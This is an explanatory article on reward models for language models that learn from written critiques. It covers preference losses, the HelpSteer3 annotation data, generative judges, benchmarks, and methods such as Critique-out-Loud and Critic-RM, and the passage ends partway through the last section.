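# Reward models trained on written critiques

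## How reward models learn from preferences, and what a critique adds

A reward model scores or ranks a language model's outputs as a stand-in for human judgement. A language model first learns by predicting the next word across a very large body of text. This gives it fluency and broad knowledge, but does not by itself make its answers helpful or safe. Developers therefore add a second stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the model answers prompts and a training algorithm makes the better kinds of answer more likely. People cannot grade every answer this takes, so a reward model learns from a limited number of human judgements and grades the rest. The language model that trains on its scores is called the policy. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of the field, describes how reward models can also pick the best of several candidate answers once training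 is over.

Most reward models learn only which of two responses a person preferred. In a smaller body of work, researchers also give them critiques, which are written explanations of what is good or bad about a response, or why one is better than another.

### Scores from preferences

Reward models usually train on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two responses and a label for the preferred one. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a large public collection in which three to five annotators compared the two responses in each of more than 40,000 samples. Annotators chose on a six-step scale, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", and justified each choice in 10 to 50 words. A conventional reward model is trained on the choice without the justification.

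In an invented example, a dog owner asks whether her dog can eat grapes. Response A opens with "No, please keep grapes away from your dog", lists three symptoms of poisoning as bullet points, and ends by advising her to call a vet if the dog has already eaten some. Response B is a single sentence: "Yes, a few grapes make a healthy treat." The annotator prefers A and writes: "B is dangerously wrong, since grapes can poison dogs. A gets this right and tells the owner to call a vet."

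A scalar reward model outputs one number per response and no text. To build one, developers take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which normally produces a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), with a layer that produces a single number. They usually take the number produced at the end of the response as the reward, $r(x, y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response.

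The numbers have no natural scale, since nobody told the annotators what a 2.0 would be. What connects them to the labels is a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the form that Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give as the canonical one, the probability that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}.$$

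Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the response the annotator chose:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

Suppose the model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The difference is 1.5, the probability that A wins is $\sigma(1.5) \approx 0.82$, and the loss is $-\ln 0.82 \approx 0.20$. If the two scores are swapped, the probability falls to 0.18 and the loss rises to 1.70. The gradient of the loss with respect to the score difference has a magnitude of one minus the probability, which is about 0.18 in the first case and 0.82 in the second, so training adjusts the scores most for pairs that the model has in the wrong order.

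Only the difference between the scores enters the loss. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as any other pair 1.5 apart, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the procedure logistic regression on reward differences, and the result a proxy rather than an absolute measurement. Some versions also use the strength of the preference. For instance, *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (Ye, Greenlee-Scott and colleagues, 2024) subtracts a margin inside the loss that is larger when annotators rated the two responses far apart. This gives the model information about how much better A is, but not about why.

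### What the label leaves open

A choice between two options carries at most one bit, and only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If four annotators in five would pick A, a label carries about 0.72 bits on average. A six-step scale raises the maximum to about 2.6 bits, and the extra information is about how strongly the annotator prefers one option.

This upper bound is also loose, because a label can be unpredictable without being informative. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats a comparison label as a binary message that can have high entropy while carrying arbitrarily little information about the annotator's considered reward. In the extreme case, the annotator flips a coin, and the label has one bit of entropy but carries no information about either response.

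Even a careful label fits many explanations. In the grapes pair, at least five features separate A from B in the direction of the label:

| Possible reason for preferring A | Fits the label | Named by the annotator |
|---|---|---|
| A is longer | yes | no |
| A has bullet points | yes | no |
| A is more polite | yes | no |
| A is correct and B is wrong | yes | yes |
| A tells the owner what to do next | yes | yes |

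The loss falls whenever A's score rises relative to B's, whichever feature the model uses to raise it. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this using a vector $\mathbf{z}$ of quality dimensions (accuracy, coherence, politeness, length and so on) and a vector $\mathbf{w}$ of their weights for the particular prompt. An ideal scalar reward would be close to $\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{z}$. The label reveals neither vector, so the model has to infer the weights from what tends to be preferred elsewhere in the data. If most preferred responses are detailed, detail gains weight on every prompt, including those where it is irrelevant.

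Labels alone will teach a scalar model to put less weight on length if the data also contain pairs in which a short correct answer beats a long wrong one. But if correctness and length always occur together in the dataset, more labels of the same kind will not separate them. A feature such as length, which correlates with the preferred response in training but is not why it is better, is called a spurious cue.

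In one example from *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an existing scalar reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation of Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" changed to "entanglement", which makes it false. Adding a remark about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the false sentence raised its score to 4.66, above that of the correct one.

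The critique of the grapes pair narrows down the possible reasons for the annotator's preference. The annotator names two, correctness and the advice to call a vet, and doesn't mention length, bullet points or politeness. This is evidence that those features didn't matter, though not proof, since someone limited to 50 words may leave out a minor reason. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) offers a way to use such evidence. It has people choose between mushrooms and point out the features that decided their choice. If someone names spice level and colour, the method infers that the other features did not matter, and generates new training pairs in which those other features are swapped but the preference stays the same. For the grapes pair, that would mean comparing a curt, plain "No, grapes can poison dogs; call a vet if he has eaten any" with a long, courteous, bulleted "Yes", with the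 first still preferred. One critique then supports many comparisons that the single label could not justify.

Written reasons can also expose a bad label. Annotators work under time pressure and, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Readers can't detect this from the label alone, but a written reason such as "A sounds much more sure of itself" gives them grounds to discount the label.

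### Reward models that write

To learn from critiques, a model needs a training objective for text, and the ordinary one for language models will do. Given the prompt, the two responses and the first part of a critique $c$, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and training raises the probability of the one that the annotator wrote:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p\big(c_t \mid x, A, B, c_{<t}\big).$$

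The grapes critique provides about two dozen such targets, where the label provided one. The model learns less from them than it would from two dozen labels, because much of any critique is grammar and common phrasing. Predicting "to" after "tells the owner", for example, teaches it nothing about dogs. The useful targets are the few that the model can predict only if it has recognized what is wrong with B, such as "poison" after "grapes can".

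A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment and then gives a verdict or score. It can be pointwise, scoring each response separately, or pairwise, comparing two. In the pairwise case the probability of its whole output splits into two factors,

$$P(c, l \mid x, A, B) = P(c \mid x, A, B)\; P(l \mid x, A, B, c),$$

where $l$ is the verdict. The first factor covers the critique, and the second covers the choice that follows from it. Wu's survey also lists a hybrid, the semi-scalar model, which has one output layer for text and another for a number.

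A scalar reward model does about as much work as generating a single token, while a generative one may need to write hundreds of tokens before it gives its judgement. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA, who made HelpSteer3, say the generative model uses more than 100 times as much compute per judgement. This matters a great deal when every sampled answer in a training run needs a score.

### Reinforcement learning for a judge

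Most preference data come without critiques, so developers often train generative reward models by reinforcement learning on the labels alone. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods such as PPO train a second network to estimate the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and compares the rewards of several attempts at the same prompt.

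For the grapes pair, the judge might write eight assessments, each with its own critique and verdict. In outcome-only training, an assessment earns a reward of 1 if its verdict is A and 0 if it is B. Each assessment $i$ then receives an advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

If six of the eight choose A, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The six right assessments each get an advantage of about +0.58, and the two wrong ones get about −1.73. The algorithm applies each assessment's advantage to all of its tokens, which makes the tokens in the right assessments more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. A clipping rule limits how far one update can move the model, and a penalty keeps it near its starting point.

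If all eight verdicts agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair. Every token in the six correct assessments gets the same advantage, +0.58, whether the assessment prefers A because grapes are poisonous or because A has bullet points. In mathematics a wrong argument rarely leads to the right answer, but a random guess between two responses is right half the time, and Wang and colleagues at Alibaba found that even strong judges gave flawed critiques with correct verdicts.

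### Four uses for the same critique

The first use of a critique is as an intermediate step before the score. Ye and colleagues have a separate language model write a critique of each response, append it to the response, and train an otherwise ordinary scalar model on the combined text. The scorer would then receive response B with a note that grapes can poison dogs, so it would not have to work this out within a single pass. A generative reward model writes its own critique before scoring, having learned to do so by imitating examples or through reinforcement learning. Both methods need a critique for each new response, so every judgement takes extra computation.

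Critiques can instead serve only as a training target. The model learns to score responses and reproduce critiques together by minimising a loss such as $\mathcal{L} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term, the auxiliary loss. After training, it only produces scores. Training the network to predict "poison" is intended to give it internal features for factual error that the score can use. Judging a response then takes no more compute than with any scalar model.

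A third group of methods rewards a judge's critiques by comparing them with the human critique. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba give an assessment a reward of 0 if its verdict is wrong, 1 if its verdict is right, and $1 + \lambda$ if its verdict is right and its critique is close enough to the human one. The extra $\lambda$ is a process reward. In the group of eight, the assessment about poison would now earn a higher reward than the one about bullet points, so the judge can still learn from a pair on which all eight verdicts are correct.

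Finally, critiques can be turned into rubrics, which are explicit lists of criteria. The grapes critique could supply two: the assessment should recognise that B is wrong about grapes being safe, and it should credit A for sending the owner to a vet. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a small set of human critiques to train a model that can then write rubrics for pairs nobody has critiqued. It also uses the rubrics to compute process rewards, so the third and fourth uses can overlap in one system.

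### What the benchmarks measure

Whether any of this helps is measured mostly by accuracy on four test sets. HelpSteer3's held-out pairs test agreement with human annotators on everyday requests, coding, science and several languages. RewardBench 2 tests whether a model can pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. It covers factuality, following exact instructions, mathematics, safety and staying on topic, and has a further set of questions with several right answers. RM-Bench tests whether a model can detect small errors even when the worse response has the more appealing style. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a judge can tell an objectively correct answer from a subtly wrong one, using 350 pairs from hard problems in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding.

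Scores on the four tests are not interchangeable. For a model trained on HelpSteer3, the first test uses data similar to the training data, while the other three are out-of-distribution, meaning that their data differ in kind. They differ mainly in how their makers built and labelled the responses, and the prompts can overlap in origin. Malik and colleagues took most of their prompts from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots that also supplied many of HelpSteer3's. RM-Bench tests most directly for reliance on spurious cues, because Liu and colleagues wrote each correct and each incorrect response in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compared all nine combinations. In the "easy" comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, and in the "hard" ones the incorrect response does. A judge that always chose the more elaborate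 response would score 100% on the easy comparisons and 0% on the hard ones.

All four benchmarks score only the judge's verdict. On the grapes pair, a judge that picks Response A gets full credit even if it does so because of the bullet points. Detecting this requires a separate standard for the critique itself, which HelpSteer3's written justifications can provide.

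## Where the critiques come from and how good they are

Much of the research on critiques uses HelpSteer3, NVIDIA's collection of preference pairs with short justifications. In *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also collected longer critiques of the same responses. For these, annotators describe how helpful one response is in 50 to 250 words, without mentioning the other.

A reward model can learn different things from the two kinds of text. A justification covers what separated the responses and usually leaves out flaws they share. A critique of one response can include those shared flaws, but it doesn't show which flaws would decide a comparison. If both answers about grapes had failed to warn the owner about raisins, which are just as dangerous, that omission would probably appear only in the longer critiques.

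### Who wrote them, and which ones survived

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged the pairs. The contractor Scale AI recruited annotators for general, science and coding prompts, and a second contractor, Translated, recruited them for prompts in 13 languages other than English. Science annotators needed a relevant degree, coding annotators work experience in software engineering, and multilingual annotators fluency. All annotators could search the web to check facts but could not use language models. Wang and colleagues' published guidelines also rule out vague claims, lists and first-person statements, and require each justification to open with the verdict and its strength.

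Annotators skipped unsafe requests and anything that asked for medical, legal or financial advice. They might have counted the question about grapes as medical. Because of these exclusions, a reward model can learn little from the collection about how to answer dangerous questions.

The NVIDIA team dropped a pair if any of its three to five annotators had marked both responses as invalid, and otherwise kept the three judgements closest to one another. It also dropped the pair if those three were more than two points apart on the scale from −3 to 3. This left 40,476 pairs: 18,638 general, 8,857 coding, 8,063 multilingual and 4,918 science. A similar filter on the longer critiques left 81,642 responses with three critiques each, or about 245,000 critiques averaging 438 characters.

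The judgements left after filtering agree closely, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). But filtering can produce much of this agreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw judgements in an earlier NVIDIA dataset. Removing outliers and disputed pairs raised it to 0.843, and also removing pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

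When the NVIDIA team read some early HelpSteer3 critiques, the outliers usually seemed to be mistaken, which is a reasonable argument for filtering them out. But filtering would also remove an annotator who was the only one to notice a real error, along with the critique explaining it.

One experiment in HelpSteer3 gives some idea of whether the critiques contain useful information. A separate group of annotators revised 14,461 responses using the critiques, and Wang and colleagues trained two models to imitate the revisions, one with the critiques as input and one without. Both models then revised new responses, the first using critiques from a model trained on the human ones. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, the model with critiques scored 86.4 and the one without scored 84.5, while the unrevised responses scored 85.0. On the easier prompts of AlpacaEval, the model with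 critiques scored 64.4 and the one without scored 67.4. The 95% intervals on Arena Hard are about ±1.5 points, so this is weak evidence that critiques help with hard requests, and there is no sign that they help with easy ones.

### Earlier human critiques

HelpSteer2-Preference was, as far as its makers knew, the first open general-purpose preference dataset with justifications written by people. It has 7,118 pairs with a clear preference and 24,698 usable justifications, some of them for pairs that ended in a tie. Annotators had almost no instructions about format, and in 7.6% of the justifications they never stated which response was better. Sometimes they listed strengths and weaknesses without comparing them, and sometimes they declared a tie, although the scale did not offer one. Wang and colleagues threw out these justifications because they thought a language model asked to repair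 them might invent content.

HelpSteer3's stricter format made the texts more uniform and much shorter, averaging 215 characters compared with 483. Shorter texts mention fewer things, and when Wang and colleagues searched both datasets for words such as "accurate" and "missing", the share of justifications touching on correctness fell from 67.7% in the older dataset to 49.4% in the newer one. These counts should be treated with some caution, because the HelpSteer2-Preference paper gives only 12.9% for the older dataset using the same list of words. However, it also reports that a language model classified 61.4% of the justifications as about correctness, which makes the higher count more believable.

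Even earlier, in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to imitate human critiques of summaries. The models' critiques helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. Like HelpSteer3's longer critiques, these point out problems in one text rather than defend a choice between two.

### What reasons cost, and whether they improve the labels

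The time annotators spend can be roughly estimated from the text lengths, assuming six characters to a word. To judge an average HelpSteer3 pair, an annotator reads about 1,000 words of conversation and responses, which takes around four minutes. The short justification adds 36 words, or about a minute of typing at 40 words a minute. The two longer critiques add nearly 150 words between them, or almost four more minutes, which comes close to doubling the time for reading and typing. This estimate leaves out thinking and fact-checking, which the label requires anyway.

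Having to give a reason might make people choose more carefully, and the better labels could offset some of that cost. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) say in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* that it does make people more careful, citing earlier annotation projects, including NVIDIA's HelpSteer3. However, all of HelpSteer3's annotators had to give reasons, so there is no comparison group. NVIDIA's researchers attribute the project's high agreement to strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, not to the justifications. The claim is plausible, but testing it would require randomly assigning some annotators to choose without writing anything.

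### Critiques written by models

Language models can write critiques far more cheaply than people can. For UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset, GPT-4 rated four responses to each of 64,000 prompts on four qualities. It gave a two- or three-sentence explanation with each rating, for a total of about a million explanations.

The simplest approach is to give a strong model the prompt and the responses and let it write critiques freely. The critiques are then limited by that model's judgement. GPT-4 picks the better response in 86.0% of the comparisons in RewardBench, an older test of reward models, well below the scores of the best reward models trained on human data. It also tends to favour its own writing.

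GPT-4's preferences may carry over to models trained on its judgements. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model with one from Skywork whose training data included judgements by GPT-4. The two models scored within about 2 points of each other on a group of RewardBench's harder questions where people had decided the right answers, but the Skywork model led by 11 to 19 points on another group where GPT-4 had decided them. A likely explanation is that the Skywork model had learned GPT-4's preferences. Those judgements were labels rather than critiques, but GPT-4's critiques would presumably pass on the same preferences.

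Free writing does offer one safeguard because the model doesn't know the label. If it argues for A in the grapes pair and the dataset labels B as better, developers can see the conflict and recheck the pair.

Label-conditioned critiques lack this safeguard because the model is shown which response won before it explains why. Every critique supports its label, so developers don't have to throw any away for reaching the wrong verdict. But if the annotator had clicked on B by mistake, a model asked to explain why B is better could write that B is brief and friendly and answers the question directly, all of which is true. The label alone would also have pushed a scalar model in the wrong direction, but without indicating which features made B better. The critique names brevity and friendliness, and a model trained on it may favor them in other comparisons.

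The size of this problem depends on how many labels are wrong or close to arbitrary. In HelpSteer2-Preference, 22% of samples had an average preference that rounded to zero, even after outliers were removed. The NVIDIA team could identify these pairs and leave them out of training because several people had judged each one. In a dataset with one annotator per pair, they would look like any others, and a label-conditioned critique would contain a confident justification for a nearly arbitrary label.

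The critiques can also come from the reward model's backbone, the language model that developers turn into the reward model. This requires no stronger teacher, but a backbone that hasn't learned that grapes are poisonous will write a favorable critique of B, and the reward model will score B with that critique in its input. Wang and colleagues conclude from their review of earlier work that critiques from general-purpose models help reward models less than critiques from a model trained to write better critiques.

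They also ran an experiment that shows a weakness of untrained critics. A 70-billion-parameter model revised its own responses using either its own critiques or those of a model trained on HelpSteer3. Its own critiques were four to five times as long as the trained model's and often asked for more detail.

| Source of the critiques | Average response length (characters) | Arena Hard score |
|---|---|---|
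| None (original responses) | 2,200 | 85.0 |
| The model itself | 3,587 | 84.6 |
| A model trained on HelpSteer3 | 2,321 | 85.4 |

The self-critiques made responses 63% longer without improving them on hard prompts. A reward model trained on such critiques could learn to reward detail for its own sake, which is one of the spurious cues that critiques are meant to counteract.

### From free text to a list of reasons

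Whole critiques are hard to compare because two critiques can make the same point in different words or mix it with several others. Wang and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team therefore split HelpSteer3's critiques into atomic reasons, each of which makes a single point. They sampled 250 examples from each of the four domains and told GPT-5 to split the critiques, keep concrete points based on evidence in the responses, drop generic statements of taste, and merge repetitions. They kept only the examples with three to seven points and named the resulting dataset HelpSteer3-Atomic.

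In one of their examples, a user asks for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with the words "count limit 100". The annotator preferred Response B, and the critique became four reasons:

| Atomic reason | Favours |
|---|---|
| A never names the product, "Tips" | B |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | B |
| A goes over 100 characters, counting the hashtags | B |
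| B leaves out the idea of playing "in advance" | A |

The last reason counts against B, the winner. Human critiques can include such concessions, but a model told to explain why B won could easily leave this one out.

The list also shows that a concrete reason can still be debatable. The user never said whether the limit was in characters or words. Three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters, but only because of their hashtags, so the third reason partly repeats the second.

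To check GPT-5's work, the Qwen researchers read 93 randomly chosen cases and judged the lists faithful to the original critiques. Even if they found no failures, a sample of that size can't rule out an error rate of about 3%. They also kept only lists of three to seven points, because very short and very long lists often came from poor critiques. That restriction is harder to defend, since it would have excluded the annotator in the grapes example, who gave two good reasons.

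Removing statements of taste also matters more in some domains than in others, since "A is more moving" may be the whole reason for preferring one poem to another. For creative writing, the team had people write the atomic reasons. Three annotators labelled each of 350 samples, and the team kept the 207 on which all three agreed.

### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

A list can match what an annotator wrote even if the annotator chose for some other reason. Psychologists have found that people readily explain choices without knowing what caused them. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, yet none gave position as a reason. Johansson and colleagues (2005) had people choose the more attractive of two faces,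 then secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Most did not notice, and many went on to explain why they had chosen it, much as a language model explains a mistaken label it is given.

Preference data may contain a similar position effect. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured the response they read last. If annotators did favour the last response, their justifications are unlikely to reveal it.

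Instructions also influence what annotators write. HelpSteer3's guidelines rank the acceptable grounds for a preference, with overall helpfulness and correctness at the top, and allow length to decide only when everything else is equal. An annotator who preferred a response for its bullet points therefore has good reason to write about correctness instead. Coding annotators used words about length or detail in 38.0% of their justifications, compared with 31.3% for general prompts. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the coding instructions, which told annotators to look for enough comments in the code. The reasons may still be sincere, because the instructions may have changed what the annotators valued as well as what they wrote.

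How much a critique's sincerity matters depends on how the critique is used. "Grapes can poison dogs" is worth learning even if the annotator chose A for its formatting, because it is true and a good reason to prefer A. But some methods also learn from what the annotator leaves out, as in the mushroom study, where an unmentioned feature counts as irrelevant. If the annotator was swayed by A's bullet points but didn't mention them, such a method would wrongly treat them as irrelevant. Researchers could test for this by adding the same bullet points to B, or removing them from A, and checking whether annotators still choose A.

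## Writing a critique first, then predicting a score

A scalar reward model can use a critique and still output a single number. Developers put the critique $c$ into the input after the response, so that the score becomes $r(x, y, c)$, and otherwise leave the preference loss as it was:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_{\text{chosen}}, c_{\text{chosen}}) - r(x, y_{\text{rejected}}, c_{\text{rejected}})\big).$$

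Each critique covers only one response, so the model can score a response without comparing it to another. Researchers developed this design in 2024. Many later judges, including those from Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, write out their verdict instead of passing the critique to a score layer. The early versions differ mainly in who writes the critiques and in whether the score layer is trained on the same kind of critique it later receives.

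### Borrowing critiques from another model

Ye and colleagues changed the least, since their reward model only learns to score. A separate language model critiques every response, both in training and at test time. Their training set had 5,000 conversations, each with two responses and one annotator's choice between them. In 86.6% of the pairs the annotator called the preferred response only slightly better.

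Six language models, ranging from Llama 2 7B Chat to GPT-4 Turbo, each wrote a short paragraph about every response. Ye and colleagues trained a separate reward model on each set of critiques, and repeated this from three different starting models. They tested the results on RewardBench, which has four parts: easy chat questions, trick questions ("Chat Hard"), safety, and reasoning in mathematics and code. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, with a plain average of the four parts added:

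| Starting model | Critic | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B base | none | 20.1 | 64.3 | 60.0 | 54.5 | 49.7 |
| | Llama 2 7B Chat | 56.7 | 49.3 | 38.8 | 43.1 | 47.0 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 24.5 | 70.0 | 62.7 | 75.0 | 58.0 |
| Command 35B base | none | 24.9 | 69.3 | 60.0 | 71.8 | 56.5 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.3 | 79.6 | 68.8 | 85.3 | 68.0 |
| Command R 35B | none | 38.5 | 73.9 | 75.1 | 90.3 | 69.5 |
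| | Command R+ | 30.7 | 77.0 | 64.1 | 72.8 | 61.1 |
| | GPT-4 Turbo | 38.0 | 82.5 | 74.1 | 87.1 | 70.4 |

GPT-4 Turbo's critiques improved both base models considerably, most of all on reasoning. With Llama 2 7B Chat's critiques, the smaller base model did worse than it did without critiques on every part except Chat.

Command R is a harder case for the method because Cohere had already trained it on a large amount of preference data. Five of the six critics lowered its average, and GPT-4 Turbo raised it by less than a point. On PandaLM, a second test with labels from three human annotators, all six critics lowered its accuracy, from 63.4% to between 51.3% and 54.7%. Most critics clearly made the model worse, though Ye and colleagues describe the results as limited improvement. Perhaps 155 training steps were too few for the model to learn when to ignore a critique.

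The baselines are also weak. Guessing would get 50% on Chat, but the two base models scored 20% and 25% without critiques. With more training pairs, accuracy on Chat rose to 91%, so 5,000 pairs left these models badly undertrained. The gains may also be smaller than reported. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-4 Turbo's critiques raised the RewardBench average by 16 and 14 points for the two base models, but a plain average of the category scores gives gains of 8 and 11.

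Their best-known estimate is that one good critique is worth about 40 preference pairs. The 40 appears to be 200,000 divided by 5,000, because the Command 35B base model trained on 5,000 pairs with GPT-4 Turbo's critiques beat the same model trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. The same calculation gives 18 for critiques from Command R+ and about 12 for critiques from Command R or Llama 2 70B Chat.

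Each pair comes with two critiques, so the figure per critique is half that. The figure also counts only the training data, but GPT-4 Turbo has to critique every new response at test time too, while a model trained on 200,000 labels needs no critiques. The number of labels a critique can replace also depends on how many labels there are already. With Command R+ as critic, the advantage over using no critiques had mostly disappeared by 200,000 pairs.

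Ye and colleagues tested whether the reward model was only repeating the critic's judgement by asking the critic, Command R+, to grade responses directly from 0 to 10. It picked the better response in only 6.7% of the reasoning pairs, or 36.9% when it wrote a critique first. A reward model using its critiques, built on the Command 35B base model, got 81.4%. But Command R+'s accuracies are probably so far below 50% because of ties, since a judge that gives both responses the same score gets no credit for the pair. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much the reward model adds.

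### Training the model to write its own

A reward model that writes its own critiques needs no outside critic at test time. Ankner, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Critique-out-Loud Reward Models*, built one by keeping the language model's original output layer and adding a second layer that produces the score. The model writes a critique $\hat{c}$ of the response and then computes $r(x, y, \hat{c})$. Training has three steps:

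1. Train the language model to imitate critiques by a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B.
2. Have the trained model write a new critique of every response in the dataset, and throw away the larger model's critiques.
3. Add the score layer and train the whole network on the new critiques with the joint loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$.

In the last step, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss on critiques the model has written, so it adds little new information. Ankner and colleagues include it to preserve the model's ability to write critiques while the preference loss changes its weights, and to limit overfitting. They tried values of $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 1.25 and found that 1.25 worked best for an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.75 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

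No human judged any of the training data. Ankner and colleagues took prompts from UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, a second public dataset, and had Llama 3 8B Instruct write two responses to each. The 405B model chose the better response. It also critiqued each response separately, without seeing the other one or its own choice, so the critiques are not label-conditioned.

On RewardBench, the models with critiques beat scalar models trained on the same pairs by 4.65 points at 8B and 5.84 points at 70B. On Chat and Safety, the 8B model with critiques beat the 70B model without them. Ankner and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 16 responses to the difficult requests in Arena Hard. Critiques raised the win rate by much less in this test, 1.84 points at 8B and 0.89 points at 70B.

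The Arena Hard result has another weakness: the judge was again the 405B model. Both kinds of reward model had learned from its choices, but only the new ones had also learned from its critiques, so some of their extra wins may come from imitating the judge more closely. RewardBench gives better evidence because its labels come from other sources.

One of the printed examples shows that the score doesn't simply follow the critique. The user asks for the smallest number that is one less than twice its reciprocal. One response correctly answers −2, and another answers −1. In its critique of the wrong response, the 8B model describes −1 as "the only valid solution", yet it scores that response at −0.0149, below the correct one at 0.0027. This small gap corresponds to a probability of only 50.4% that the correct response is better.

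### Why the score needs the model's own critiques

In training, the score layer also learns how much to rely on a critique, and this depends on which model wrote it. That is why it can make sense to replace a 405B model's critiques with those of a much smaller model.

Suppose both models praise every good response, but the 405B model also praises 5% of bad ones and the smaller model praises 30%. Praise from the 405B model then multiplies the odds that a response is good by 20, while praise from the smaller model multiplies them by only 3.3. Now suppose the smaller model praises the answer that recommends grapes for dogs as friendly and concise. Based on the answer alone, the score layer would put the odds at 8 to 1 that it is bad.

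- If the layer learned from the 405B model's critiques, it gives the praise a factor of 20, and the answer comes out as good at 2.5 to 1.
- If it learned from the smaller model's critiques, it gives the praise a factor of 3.3, and the answer stays bad at 2.4 to 1.

The numbers are invented, and multiplying them treats the answer and the critique as independent evidence, but the problem is general. A score layer trained only on reliable critiques gives too much weight to unreliable ones. It may also have learned to rely on phrases that the smaller model rarely uses.

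Ankner and colleagues tested this by training the reward model to score responses using the 405B model's critiques, then having it use its own critiques at test time. Accuracy on RewardBench fell by 5.60 points at 8B and 3.03 at 70B. Subtracting these losses from the earlier gains puts the 8B model about a point below a scalar model without critiques, and the 70B model about 3 points above one. When picking the best of 16 responses, both sizes did worse than their scalar counterparts, by about 1.5 points at 8B and 0.7 at 70B, so the mismatch can outweigh the benefit of the critiques.

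In *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) made the opposite choice for a reward model that judges answers about images and videos. More than 50 annotators scored and ranked responses to about 30,000 queries and explained their decisions, which took over eight minutes per question for the longer image tasks. The explanations were accurate but terse, so the researchers had GPT-4o expand them, with instructions not to add claims. They then trained a 7B model to write these expanded critiques and to score responses, weighting the two losses equally.

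Throughout training, the score layer receives the reference critique rather than one the model has written, a practice called teacher forcing. Zhang and colleagues chose it because the model's own critiques are poor early in training. Ankner and colleagues avoid this problem by finishing the critique training before they start training the model to predict scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested several versions on 170 pairs held out from their own dataset. The stricter measure in the last column counts a prompt as correct only if the model correctly ranks every pair of responses to it.

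| Critiques in training | Critique at test time | Pairs correct | Prompts fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 75% | 50% |
| Annotators' own words | the model's | 79% | 57% |
| Annotators' words, expanded by GPT-4o | the model's | 85% | 67% |
| Annotators' words, expanded by GPT-4o | the human reference | 93% | 87% |

Learning to write critiques raised accuracy by 10 points, and more than half of that came from GPT-4o's expansion. Replacing the generated critique with the human one added another 8 points. The mismatch can't account for all 8, because the human critique comes from the same annotation that defines the right answer and so nearly reveals the label. Separating the effect of the mismatch from the effect of worse critiques would require also training the score on the model's own critiques.

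The generated critiques raised accuracy on long answers about images from 70% to 100%, but lowered it on short answers from 79% to 71%. When the same model received the human critique instead, it got every short pair right.

With 170 pairs, an accuracy of 85% has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the true margin is wider because many pairs share a prompt. On an outside benchmark for vision-language reward models, the model averaged 50.2% against GPT-4o's 62.4%. That comparison didn't include a version of the model without critiques, so it can't show whether the 10-point gain carries over to other data.

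### Filtering critiques with the label

Both of these methods start with critiques from people or from a stronger model. A developer training one of the best available models has no stronger model to use, so Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Generated Critiques Boost Reward Modeling for Language Models*, train a model on its own critiques. Their method, Critic-RM, uses Llama 3.1 70B Instruct both to write the critiques and to initialize the reward model.

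For each response, the model writes ten critiques, each ending in a grade from 1 to 10. Yu and colleagues keep a preference pair only if the chosen response has a higher average grade than the rejected one. The model writes the critiques without access to the preference label, which is used only to filter the pairs.

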